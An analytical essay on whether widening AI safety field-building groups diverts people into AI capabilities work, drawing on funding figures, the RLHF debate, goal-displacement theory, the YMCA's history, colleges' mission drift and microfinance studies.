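# Does broadening AI safety groups into general AI communities redirect talent toward capabilities?

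## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. The field is young, and a good part of its effort goes into recruiting. Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, means bringing people into a field and training, connecting or housing them, as opposed to doing the field's research or policy work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes research fellowships, university clubs, shared offices, conferences, podcasts and grantmaking among its examples.

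Some of these groups started with people who already worried about AI and later opened up to engineers, founders and students interested in AI in general. Critics say this turns the groups into a recruiting channel for the companies that build more powerful AI. Defenders answer that a larger and more varied field is worth losing some people to those companies. 80,000 Hours, which does field-building itself and recommends it as a career, concedes that field-builders sometimes steer people into work with a negative effect, but thinks this happens much less often than good outcomes. It reasons partly that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, so they are less likely to follow bad suggestions. That is less reassuring about the case the critics have in mind, where a job suits someone very well but makes the world more dangerous.

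Much of the dispute depends on what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. Safety work is work whose main aim is to make AI systems less dangerous, or to help institutions handle the danger. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more widely useful. Because the first definition depends on aim and the second on effect, a single job can meet both. Jobs are hardest to classify at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most powerful models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because they employ people to do both kinds of work, sometimes on the same model.

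### The size of the field and its money

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017, and that over a thousand did by 2025. In 2025 roughly 600 people did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Counts like these cover organisations known for safety work and leave out university researchers who study the same problems under another label. Looser estimates from 2026 put the number of researchers at a few thousand.

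Kairos, which supports student safety groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that around 2,000 people will attend AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only about 300 will attend fellowships for other roles, according to 80,000 Hours. That is more fellows in one year than people counted in the whole field the year before. Some people attend two fellowships and some places are part-time, so there will be fewer newcomers than places. Even so, safety organisations would have to grow very fast to hire them all, and they are already short of senior researchers who could supervise juniors.

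Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly with AI in mind. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in grants for technical safety research that same year, up from $46 million in 2024. The grantmaker therefore spent about as much on finding and training people as on technical research. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of funders that relies partly on guesses from public information, estimates its total AI safety giving in 2025 at about $400 million.

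All of these figures are changing. In March 2026 the chief executive warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Two months later, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams expected the organization to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its largest donor alone. The bulletin's rows add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, a frontier laboratory.

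All this is small compared with the general market for AI skills. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development roles between January 2010 and February 2026. That figure counts postings rather than people, and most of these employers are far from the frontier of AI development. But a safety group open to anyone interested in AI draws on students and engineers who would ordinarily look for jobs in this market.

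### Two jobs on the border

A researcher on a frontier laboratory's safety team who tests each new model for deceptive behaviour before release is doing safety work, if we judge by the task. The answer is less clear if we judge by the employer, because the company pays the researcher from sales of powerful models and the tests help it release the next one.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, the field's largest research fellowship, discussed the problem in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd thinks that whether researchers need to be inside a laboratory depends on what they study. People who study the internal workings of models do excellent work on freely available ones a step behind the frontier, while research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one needs the newest systems more. Kidd also sees a case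 for a laboratory that stays close to the frontier with a safer product, since regulators could then point to it and hold its rivals to the same standard, though he also called the present race between laboratories "very reckless". Someone who shares all these views could still count the tester's job either way.

The other example is an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions. A raw language model only continues the text it is given. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Engineers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. Safety researchers developed the technique as a step towards AI that does what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to be worth paying for.

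In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano still stands behind the work he did on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, though he does not think all RLHF research is automatically good. He argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also argued that if the safety community avoided every problem whose solution makes AI useful, it would lack the engineering skill to implement its own ideas. A critic replied that the claim about revenue was baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed little from its predecessor except in its use of RLHF. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as some $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

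The $10 billion is a guess, as the critic said. He and Kidd disagree mostly about how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF. Kidd, who described himself as on the fence about RLHF, thought the idea was already circulating and that someone else would have invented it before much longer. His general position is that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people move faster with AI once they trust that they can steer it.

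If that is right, no rule will sort jobs cleanly, and the choice of rule can decide the result. CSET defines the AI development workforce as the people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems. Under that definition the engineer counts as an AI developer, whatever the motive, but would count as a safety researcher under a rule based on the worker's own account. A usable count of alumni therefore has to list safety staff at frontier laboratories separately, so that readers who disagree about how to classify them can add them to either side.

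### Four kinds of broadening

Broadening means widening a safety group's audience, subject, name or recommended careers beyond reducing AI risk. For example, a university club might run a reading group on AI risk for a dozen committed students. It widens its audience if it advertises to all computer science students, its subject if it adds evenings on building AI products, and its name if it changes "AI Safety Club" to "AI Club". It widens its recommended careers if its careers page lists start-ups and ordinary engineering jobs at frontier labs. A club can make any one of these changes without the others. Changing the name but not the reading list may only raise attendance, while changing the careers page can matter a good deal even if the same dozen students read it.

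MATS made several such changes without becoming a general AI programme. Its initials used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS's analysis of its 2026 admissions, they stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. The announcement of the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* widens the range of subjects with a biosecurity track and the range of careers with a track for founders and field-builders. Neither track in itself directs people towards building more powerful models. The biosecurity track may lead people out of AI altogether, and the effect of the founders' track depends on which organisations they start. The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains writers to report on AI, attracts a new audience, few of whom a laboratory would hire to train a model. So it matters which subjects and careers a group adds, and which people it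 attracts.

### Three routes to a capabilities job

Suppose a group has broadened and more of its alumni now do capabilities work. This could have happened in at least three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

The group's aims may have changed. Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organisation's means, such as growth or membership, replace its original ends. The group's budgets, teaching material and reports to funders would be better evidence of this than its mission statement, which can stay the same for years after everyone has stopped consulting it. A club that used to report how many members went into safety research and now reports attendance has changed its aims. If this is how broadening redirects talent, the documents should change before the careers do, and the same sort of entrant should end up in different jobs than before.

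Or the aims may have stayed the same while different people joined. This is selection, in which the programme's choice of participants, or their own choice to join, affects where they later work regardless of what the programme teaches. In an invented example, a club has 20 members, of whom 10 go into safety work and 1 into capabilities work. It then opens to a wider group and 80 more people join, of whom 4 go into safety and 24 into capabilities. The share of members entering safety work falls from 50% to 14%, even though the number rises from 10 to 14 and nobody has been diverted. To distinguish this pattern from a change of aims, an observer needs application forms or entry surveys that record what people planned when they arrived.

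The remaining route is through the job market, which could move people into capabilities work even if a group's aims and entrants stay the same. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies can pay employees millions of dollars to speed up progress, which safety organisations cannot match. It also says that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction of whom have what the employer wants. People who trained for safety work but couldn't find a safety job still need work, and the AI companies are hiring. Evidence for this route would be a gap between what alumni intended when they finished and what they did next, along with a record of the offers they turned down or never received. If the job market is the cause, groups that never broadened should show the same gap in the same years, and broadening would not be to blame. High pay is an imperfect guide to this route, though, since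 Coefficient Giving reports that safety staff at the big AI companies can also earn millions a year.

The routes can combine. Newcomers who outnumber the founding members may eventually choose the organisers, and the group's aims then change as well.

### What the alumni would have done otherwise

The evidence that groups most often have is a list of alumni and their employers. This list cannot settle the question alone because it does not show the counterfactual, which is what each participant would have done if the programme had not existed. Three graduates of one course who now train models at the same laboratory would look the same on the list, even if the course affected them differently. The first may have accepted the job before the course began, so the course made no difference to their career. The second may have been on the way to becoming a safety researcher but met a recruiter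 at a course dinner, so the safety field lost a researcher and the laboratory gained an engineer. The third may have been going into banking before the course led them to the laboratory, which gained another engineer.

The same gap affects the evidence of benefits. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time safety roles. It assumes that the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to enter the field, and so credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. This follows from the assumption, since about 909 of every 1,000 entrants would then have entered anyway and 91 would not. But the 10% is only an assumption, chosen to be modest, and the calculation leaves out the other 6,000 people. For those who went on to build more powerful models, we would need a separate estimate of how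 much the courses raised their chance of doing so, which might be zero or well above 10%.

Asking people what influenced their careers comes closer to an answer. According to 80,000 Hours, when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. This is decent evidence that such projects change careers, but weak evidence about the direction of the change. The survey went to people who were working on these risks or seemed likely to, so anyone a programme had led into capabilities work was unlikely to receive it.

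Supporters of a programme usually compare it with no programme, but the dispute over broadening calls for comparing a broadened group with the same group kept narrow. A broadened group may be better than no group and still send fewer people into safety work than it would have if it had stayed narrow. A good study would follow cohorts from before and after the change, or compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, and would record everyone's plans at the start. Few AI safety groups are old enough to have such records, whereas some older nonprofits widened their membership generations ago. Even with good evidence, someone would have to judge how many extra capabilities hires would cancel out one extra safety hire.

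## The YMCA and the theory of goal displacement

George Williams founded the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) in London in 1844 as a society for converting young men, but it is now known mostly for its gyms and swimming pools. *Youth Ministries*, an encyclopedia article, describes the YMCA as one of the organisations that turned a tactic of religious revivals, seeking converts among the young, into a permanent programme. It eventually became a recreation centre for people of all ages and faiths.

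Since the 1960s, sociologists have used the YMCA to study how an organisation's purpose changes as it serves a wider public. They drew on an older theory, goal displacement, which several authors developed between 1911 and 1956 from studies of political parties, government offices, a federal dam-building agency and evening classes for adults.

### How means become ends

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, wanted to know why socialist parties that demanded democracy from the state practised so little of it themselves. He published *Political Parties* in 1911, a few years after leaving the German Social Democrats. The chapters reprinted as *Oligarchy* (1966) begin with the size of the organisation. Ten thousand members cannot meet and argue, so they send delegates, whom they watch closely at first. Italian farm workers' leagues, for example, required four-fifths of the votes to elect a chief,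 and every member had to sign an authorisation before the chief could negotiate over wages. As the business grows more complicated, members choose delegates with special knowledge, then pay them to work full time, and after that see little more than summary reports. Later in the book, Michels argues that officials who live off the party avoid whatever might endanger it, so its survival comes to matter more to them than the revolution.

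Michels wrote of a sociological law. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), a critique from the left, grants that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional staff. This weaker claim is easier to defend than a law and allows exceptions.

Michels also recorded what became of students at the school the German party opened in Berlin in 1906 to train future officials of the party and the trade unions. Of 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were already established employees of the movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour. Michels noticed that students who did not get a post tended to resent the party for encouraging them to study.

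The American sociologist Robert Merton was more interested in ordinary officials than in leaders. In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), he described a process he called "displacement of goals", which has four steps. A bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it trains its staff to follow the rules strictly. The staff come to treat the rules as absolute and forget that they serve a purpose. They then cannot adapt to cases that the rule-makers did not foresee. As a result, the habits that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship papers because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had travelled on a ship flying the American flag. Merton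 thought that promotion by seniority and the promise of a pension encouraged displacement of goals.

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick used the term co-optation for what an organisation does when it brings outsiders into its policy-making to survive a threat. The outsiders provide the support it needs, but its policy shifts towards their interests. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. The TVA needed allies in places that distrusted Washington, so it handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby for the better-off farmers. The TVA gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, and it sided against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers.

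Ozan Jaquette's *Why Do Colleges Become Universities?* (2013) summarises Burton Clark's 1956 account of adult education in California, where state funding depended on enrolment. The schools had taught immigrants basic skills and citizenship. When immigration fell after 1925, enrolments fell too, so administrators added subjects to attract other students. Eventually, whether a course started or continued depended mainly on enrolment, and educators no longer decided what the schools should teach. Clark called this an "enrollment economy". He expected the same outcome wherever an organisation's aim has shaky public support and the organisation has neither a dependable clientele nor an outside group willing to sustain it.

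Merton's officials stick to their routines when they should adapt, whereas Clark's administrators adapt until little of the original purpose remains. Anyone using the theory has to say in advance which to expect, or it will fit any outcome. Much of the difference seems to come from how the organisations are funded. A naturalisation office keeps its budget however badly it treats Balchen, but an adult school loses funding when it loses students.

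### From evangelism to swimming lessons

The American YMCAs first added other activities for religious reasons. Robert McBurney, who ran the New York association, saw gymnasiums and classes as a way to draw young men to religion. The building it opened on 23rd Street in 1869 had a hall seating 1,500 people, a large gymnasium, a bowling alley, a library of 20,000 volumes and rooms for 400 residents. *YMCA and the Development of Informal and Youth Work Education* (2024) puts its cost at about $15 million in 2021 money and describes it as the model for nearly all of the thousand or so buildings that followed before the First World War. The associations had to cover the running costs of such buildings whether or not they converted anyone. The number of paid secretaries, as the YMCA called its managers, rose from 3 in 1866 to over 400 by 1885.

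Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton's *From Evangelism to General Service* (1963) traces what followed. Between 1860 and about 1900, many associations argued over how much physical training to offer and whether to preach to the general public or only to young men. Meanwhile, formal religious activity was declining. Zald and Denton attributed the change to four features of the organisation.

The YMCA depended on fees from the people who used its services. A branch could lose money if members quit over a shabby gymnasium, but not if they skipped Bible class, so its manager heard about problems with the gymnasium much sooner. Investors can influence an organization in a similar way, as critics of commercial microfinance allege.

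The YMCA's structure was also federal. The reference article *Youth Organizations* explains that each local YMCA is a separate corporation with its own board and staff. The national body has never claimed to be more than a "national resource office", according to Athletic Business' *Local YMCAs Enjoy Operational Autonomy, But National Y Determines Financial Viability*. A branch could therefore try swimming lessons or a hostel without asking the others, and the national body could not order every branch to keep holding prayer meetings.

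Zald and Denton's other two features concern belief. The secretaries had no highly developed ideology and depended on their local boards, so they had few grounds for refusing a popular new activity. The official goal had also become the development of character, which could justify a summer camp or a bookkeeping class as easily as a sermon, so the YMCA could do less evangelism without renouncing it.

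The membership rules help show which of these pressures came first. From 1869 the American associations let only members of evangelical churches vote and hold office, although other men could join and use the facilities. Religious work was already declining before 1900, while this rule was still in force, so the decline is hard to explain by newcomers outvoting the founders, as a reader of Selznick might. It fits Clark's explanation better, since people without a vote still paid fees. The associations later relaxed the rule, which Zald and Denton count as a further source of flexibility.

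By 1980 the American YMCA had more than eleven million members in 1,868 branches and relied largely on membership and programme fees for income. It kept a formal Christian basis. John Murdock's essay *Keeping the "C" in the YMCA* contrasts that basis with today's "swim and gym" and also describes efforts at religious renewal. The national organisation began calling itself "the Y" only in 2010, generations after its programme had changed.

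The religious aim did not fade equally everywhere. A 1957 editorial in the evangelical magazine Christianity Today complained that spiritual life was weak in many branches and almost absent in some. But it called the country's largest association, at Kannapolis in North Carolina, exceptional, reporting that it had 12,000 members and still used recreation and education to support Christian witness. The town had grown up around the Cannon textile mills, so the branch may have had a patron as well as paying members, which would fit the theory. Even so, Kannapolis shows that a branch could grow very large without giving up its religious work.

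Student branches have a mixed record. In *I Have Grown Up* (2016), a history of the YMCA at the University of Georgia, Kerr Ramsay describes how college associations came to provide housing, tutoring, job placement and recreation as well as religious activity. The Georgia branch rose and fell between 1889 and 1948, so useful services did not guarantee its survival. But a YMCA-sponsored student conference in 1886 led to the Student Volunteer Movement, which recruited thousands of American students as foreign missionaries. The YMCA was therefore supplying people for its most demanding religious career during the same decades in which its ordinary branches were turning to sport.

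Zald and Denton's study therefore gives good evidence that the YMCA's activities and public purpose changed, and a plausible account of why. It gives much less evidence about whether the churches lost converts as a result. That depends on how many young men a purely evangelical YMCA would have reached, and such an association might have stayed small or closed. The YMCA's new members also did not work against its old aim, even if they joined for the pool and ignored the chapel, whereas critics of broadened AI safety groups fear that members will go on to make the original problem worse.

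### The polio charity that found a new cause

Some organisations change their aim openly. Franklin Roosevelt, who had been disabled by polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It was later renamed the March of Dimes, after its method of collecting small sums from millions of people. By 1954 it was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS's account of the polio campaign. That year its leaders still described preventing polio as their final objective. In April 1955 the results of a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked, and the foundation's volunteers could see that the work they had signed up for would soon be finished.

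David Sills of Columbia University published a study of the foundation's volunteers, *The Volunteers*, in 1957. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the foundation's problem as what to do with the energy and devotion of volunteers who have accomplished their task. Sills wrote of a succession of goals, in which an organisation has achieved or nearly achieved its aim but still has its members, skills and income, so its leaders choose another aim that can use them. In 1958 the foundation announced it would take on birth defects and arthritis. *The March of Dimes Foundation*, a reference article, dates the shift of focus to the 1960s, and the March of Dimes now describes its purpose as the health of all mothers and babies.

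The foundation had largely solved the problem it was founded to solve, at least in the United States, and it told its supporters what it would do next, so a donor who cared only about polio could stop giving. In goal displacement, the original problem and the official commitment to it remain, but the money and staff time go elsewhere. Supporters may keep giving for years without realising how little of their money goes to the original aim.

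Deliberate succession can be self-interested. The foundation could have closed when its work was finished, but its staff had the same reasons as Michels's party officials to keep it open. Still, an open decision lets supporters accept or reject the change. AI safety groups cannot say that their original problem is solved, so one that turns to general AI education cannot claim to be following the foundation's example. But if it announces the change and says what share of its budget will move, its funders can at least decide whether to pay for it. MATS's publicly announced biosecurity track meets this standard, although it adds to the old aim rather than replacing it.

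### Testing the theory on organisations that did not change

Most of these authors wrote about organisations that had already changed. Zald and Denton looked back over the YMCA's history and found four features that would explain its flexibility, but a single case cannot show how many other organisations had fees, autonomous branches and vague aims but did not change. Zald and Roberta Ash later argued, in 1966, that organisations within social movements may also split, merge, disappear or become more radical, depending on their circumstances.

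Jaquette's study is a better test because it includes colleges that did not drift from their mission. It follows all 678 private American colleges that a 1973 classification listed as liberal arts colleges, meaning small institutions that mostly taught subjects such as literature, history and physics to undergraduates. Jaquette counted a college as having drifted if it replaced "College" with "University" in its name. Between 1966 and 2010, 175 did so, a little over a quarter of those that had not already changed. Of the 678, 124 closed or merged, including 8 that had first become universities.

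Jaquette's results fit Clark's explanation fairly well. A college was more likely to change its name after its first-year enrolment fell. Jaquette's estimates imply that, other things equal, halving first-year enrolment raised the odds of a name change in a given year by about a third. This effect faded once Jaquette took account of what the colleges taught, which suggests that colleges short of students added professional courses and only later changed their names. Colleges were also more likely to change their names if other members of their consortium had done so.

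If dependence on fees causes drift, colleges with more income from gifts and endowments should have drifted less, but Jaquette found no such effect over the full period. Problems with the measure may partly explain this. It is a proportion that should normally lie between 0 and 1, yet its standard deviation is 4.8, so the data must contain some extreme values. Jaquette also had no data on staff, presidents or trustees, who might have defended a college's original purpose, and acknowledges that the study may therefore exaggerate outside pressure.

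Selectivity made a much clearer difference. Of the 41 most selective colleges in 1972, only Antioch became a university. Among the 125 least selective, 20% became universities and survived, 57% closed, and 23% were still colleges in 2010. This is a point in favour of broadening, since for many weak colleges the alternative to changing was to close. Selective colleges could choose among applicants who already wanted what they taught, so they had less reason to teach something else.

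A strong tradition is another possible defence. In 1972 Clark described how a shared story about a college's founding and achievements, which he called an organisational saga, inspires loyalty and helps the college keep good people. Jaquette found that older colleges changed less often, and that a college a century older than another had roughly 70% lower odds of changing. But Clark based his idea on three colleges, Reed, Swarthmore and Antioch, and one of them, Antioch, became a university. The college later closed and has since reopened.

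Colleges can also change what they teach without changing their names. Among colleges of middling selectivity that never became universities, the typical share of degrees in professional subjects such as business rose from 33% in 1970 to 60% in 2010. Among those that did become universities, it rose from 43% to 69%, almost the same increase. The two groups differed more in size and in the number of master's degrees they awarded. Jaquette also cites Michael Delucchi's finding that 70% of the institutions he studied claimed a liberal arts curriculum while awarding at least 60% of their degrees in professional fields.

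Other organisations have grown large and kept their purpose. Youth With a Mission (YWAM), an evangelical body that Loren Cunningham founded in 1960, recruited young people with little formal training and became one of the largest Christian movements in the world. Mission Frontiers' *YWAM's Transformation* describes it as highly decentralised, so local autonomy alone cannot explain what happened to the YMCA. YWAM's staff generally raise their own support from churches and friends, who are paying for missionary work and would notice if it stopped. Alcoholics Anonymous, founded in 1935, also consists of self-governing groups and has around two million members. Its written traditions commit every group to a single primary purpose, helping alcoholics, and require groups to refuse outside contributions. These two examples are as hand-picked as the YMCA, but they show that an organisation can be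 large and decentralised and still keep its aim.

### What to expect when a group widens

These cases suggest that broadening a group is most likely to displace its original aim when its income depends on attendance and its stated purpose is loose enough to cover whatever attracts a crowd. The risk is lower if applicants compete to join because of the original aim, or if someone outside the group cares about that aim and checks that the group still pursues it.

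AI safety groups have some protection here, because few of them depend on fees and their largest funder, Coefficient Giving, shares their original aim. California's adult schools lacked that kind of outside support. But it only helps if the funder looks at what a group's members learn and do. If the funder renews a student club's grant because 300 people came to its events, the grant works much like a fee, and the organisers will learn which events bring people in. A talk by a start-up founder will probably draw more students than a seminar on deceptive behaviour in language models. A purpose such as "helping AI go well" can cover both events, so it would serve the club as character development served the YMCA.

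The colleges and the YMCA also suggest that a group's calendar and budget will change first, followed by the kind of staff it hires and the people it admits. Its name may change last or never, so a club that has just renamed itself may have changed in these other ways some time ago.

None of the classic cases, however, shows members leaving to work for the other side. The theory concerns what an organisation does with its own time and money, and a club that drifted into general AI education might merely become useless for safety without moving anyone into capabilities work. The critics' claim also depends on AI jobs drawing members away, and the YMCA had no such rival for its members. Selznick's TVA comes closest, because the outsiders it admitted had interests that conflicted with parts of its programme and enough influence to pursue them. If that precedent holds, the most worrying groups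 are those where people with a stake in building more powerful AI help choose the speakers, the curriculum or the next organisers.

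## Microfinance: did commercial growth change whom lenders served?

Microfinance lenders make very small loans, usually without collateral, to poor people who cannot borrow from ordinary banks. Many started as charities and later took in investors and hired bankers, hoping to reach more borrowers without relying on donors.

Some supporters feared that commercial growth would cause mission drift, in which an organisation's work gradually departs from its stated purpose. Critics often trace this drift to the organisation's sources of income. The idea overlaps with goal displacement, but microfinance gives researchers much better evidence than the YMCA did, because lenders record every loan, whereas nobody recorded how many members the swimming pool drew away from the chapel. The industry is also large. Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microfinance*, cite an estimate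 of 140 million borrowers owing $120 billion.

In the *Handbook of Microfinance*, Armendáriz and Szafarz judge mission drift against the purpose a lender advertises. If a lender claims to reduce poverty, the test is whether it still lends to poor people. Researchers seldom know borrowers' incomes, so they mostly use average loan size as a proxy, assuming that poorer people borrow less.

### The Compartamos share sale

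Compartamos began in Mexico in 1990 as a charity that lent to small businesses, mainly women's. Some of its early grants came from CGAP, a development group that promotes financial services for the poor. It became a finance company in 2000 and a bank in 2006, and by the end of that year it had 616,000 borrowers. On 20 April 2007 its owners sold 30% of the bank on the stock market. According to CGAP, investors tried to buy 13 times as many shares as were available, and the price rose 22% on the first day.

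The owners had originally paid about $6 million for all their shares, according to CGAP's longer note on the sale (2007). Organizations with a public purpose owned about two-thirds of the company. *What Would Leland Stanford Do?*, a June 2007 paper on the sale, lists the original charity with 39.2%, a fund of the American nonprofit ACCION with 18.1% and the World Bank's private-sector arm with 10.6%. Directors and managers held 23.7%, and other private Mexican investors held the rest. Grants had paid for most of the charity's stake, so donors had helped build a company that was now making some of its managers rich.

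Salmon (2007), in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*, put Compartamos's interest rates above 100% a year and its return on equity above 50%, which is extraordinary for a bank. Salmon concluded that the profits had come at the expense of the poor. The Center for Global Development described a split between people who wanted a fast-growing commercial industry to reach millions more borrowers and people dismayed to see businessmen make fortunes from the poor.

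Compartamos replied that its mission had not changed and that profits let it reach more poor people, sooner, than a charity could. The Star Tribune reported that serving each client cost it about $152 a year, on an average loan of $450. Running costs alone were therefore about a third of the loan, so such a lender has to charge far more than an ordinary bank. But these costs do not explain a rate near 100%, and the return on equity suggests that much of the difference was profit. The growth argument also does not justify the share sale very well, because the sale was not meant to raise money for operations or expansion, according to FutureLearn. In CGAP's own review, *Reflexiones del CGAP sobre la oferta pública inicial de Compartamos*, Rosenberg (2007) pointed out that some of the questions raised would have arisen without any sale.

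According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a lender can put profit before its mission either by charging its existing clients more or by seeking wealthier ones. Critics accused Compartamos mostly of overcharging. The large studies of mission drift test for a shift to wealthier clients, so they could find no drift even if every lender had doubled its prices.

The Compartamos figures don't clearly show whether the lender shifted toward wealthier clients. According to FutureLearn, its number of clients grew 46% a year between 2001 and 2006, while the total amount it lent grew 60% a year. The average loan must therefore have grown by nearly 10% a year, which looks like drift by the usual measure.

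### What a larger average loan can mean

A rise in average loan size may not mean that a lender has drifted toward richer clients. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* explains that a client's first few loans reflect the lender's caution more than the client's needs. The lender starts with a small sum and offers more once the client has repaid it, so a lender that kept the same clients for five years would report larger and larger loans. CGAP accepts loan size only as a very rough guide to poverty and calls it a serious mistake to treat an increase as proof of drift.

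Average loan size also doesn't show how many poor clients a lender serves. Suppose a lender has 100 poor clients who each borrow $100, and it adds 20 shopkeepers who each borrow $1,000. Its average loan rises from $100 to $250, though it still serves all 100 poor clients. If it had dropped 50 of them when it added the shopkeepers, the average would have risen to about $357. Both changes look like drift, but only the second leaves fewer poor people with loans.

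The measure can also miss drift. Rigol and Roth found that loan officers hold back borrowers who have reached the upper limit for microloans and could move on to larger business loans. They attribute this partly to how lenders pay their officers. A lender's loans can therefore stay small even though some of its clients are no longer very poor.

The economists Mersland and Strøm suggest better measures, such as the average loan to new customers and the share of clients below a poverty line. Looking only at new customers' loans would help distinguish a change in whom the lender recruits from progress among its existing customers. Surveying people when they join an AI safety group would help make the same distinction for its members.

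Even complete data on clients' poverty would not show whether the loans helped, because a lender can keep serving the poorest borrowers without making them less poor. Rigol and Roth describe an academic consensus that microfinance does not significantly improve livelihoods.

### Comparing hundreds of lenders

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) was the first large international comparison. It covers 124 lenders in 49 countries, which probably served more than half of the world's microfinance customers. The lenders fall into three types. Village banks run each branch as one large group that partly governs itself. Group lenders make loans to individuals in groups of three to ten, whose members must cover for anyone who fails to repay. Individual lenders use ordinary contracts with one borrower.

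| | Village banks | Group lenders | Individual lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 20 | 48 | 56 |
| Average loan | $149 | $431 | $1,220 |
| Women among borrowers | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| Subsidy as a share of funding | over a third | 28% | 11% |
| Average return on assets | −8% | −5% | 1% |

Of the three types, only individual lenders made money on average, and they had the largest loans and the fewest women among their clients. Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and BancoSol in Bolivia, the two best-known pioneers of group lending, have both switched to individual loans. Cost is part of the attraction, since among individual lenders the cost per dollar lent fell as loans grew, until the typical loan reached two to three times the country's income per head.

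In the sample as a whole, self-sufficient lenders did not make significantly larger loans than those that relied on subsidies. After Cull and colleagues controlled for age, size and other differences, the more self-sufficient lenders among those lending to individuals made smaller loans and lent more to women. By contrast, larger individual and group lenders made larger loans and served a smaller proportion of women. Older individual lenders also did somewhat worse on these measures. Village banks showed no such pattern.

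This is weaker evidence about drift than it may appear, because the data contain only one observation of each lender, usually from 2002. Big lenders had better-off clients than small ones, but some may have had such clients from the start. Very poor people made up a smaller part of big lenders' business, but the study could not establish whether these lenders still reached more of them in total. Defenders of a broadened safety group likewise point to the number of people it sends into safety work rather than the proportion.

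Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, followed 379 lenders in 74 countries over time, using rating agency reports from 1998 to 2008 that usually gave about four years of figures for each lender. Adjusted for price differences between countries, the average loan was 2.2% smaller in 2007 than in 1999. Income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly the same period, so one might have expected loans to grow even if lenders' clients were no better off relative to their neighbours. Group lending became slightly more common, and lenders did not move towards the cities. The one bad sign was that the share of lenders with a policy of favouring women fell by about a third between 2001 and 2007.

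Mersland and Strøm concluded that there was no general mission drift. This fairly describes the industry average, but they acknowledge that the rating agencies may have rated lenders with smaller loans later in the period. If so, newly rated lenders could have kept the average loan small while those rated earlier moved towards richer clients. All the lenders had also agreed to be rated, mostly to attract outside funding, so the sample leaves out those that did not want a rating.

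Their other results are more useful for explaining drift where it does happen. The average loan tended to be larger when a lender earned more profit or spent more per client. The link with cost was stronger and appeared under all three of their statistical methods, while the link with profit disappeared under one. A one-standard-deviation increase in cost per client went with an increase of about 0.85 standard deviations in the average loan, compared with 0.54 for profit.

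These findings partly support both sides of an old argument. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank, held that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme. Others expected the profit motive to make lenders more efficient and so more willing to seek out poor customers. Mersland and Strøm found some sign of pressure toward better-off clients, but lenders can offset it by cutting costs. An inefficient charity may therefore face more pressure to find richer clients than an efficient business does.

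Some lenders can drift even when the industry average is steady. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which used 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries, found signs of drift among those commercialising fastest. Their loans were larger because their mix of clients had changed. This is closer to what critics mean by drift than a rise in average loan size caused by returning customers, but a single year of data is weak evidence of change.

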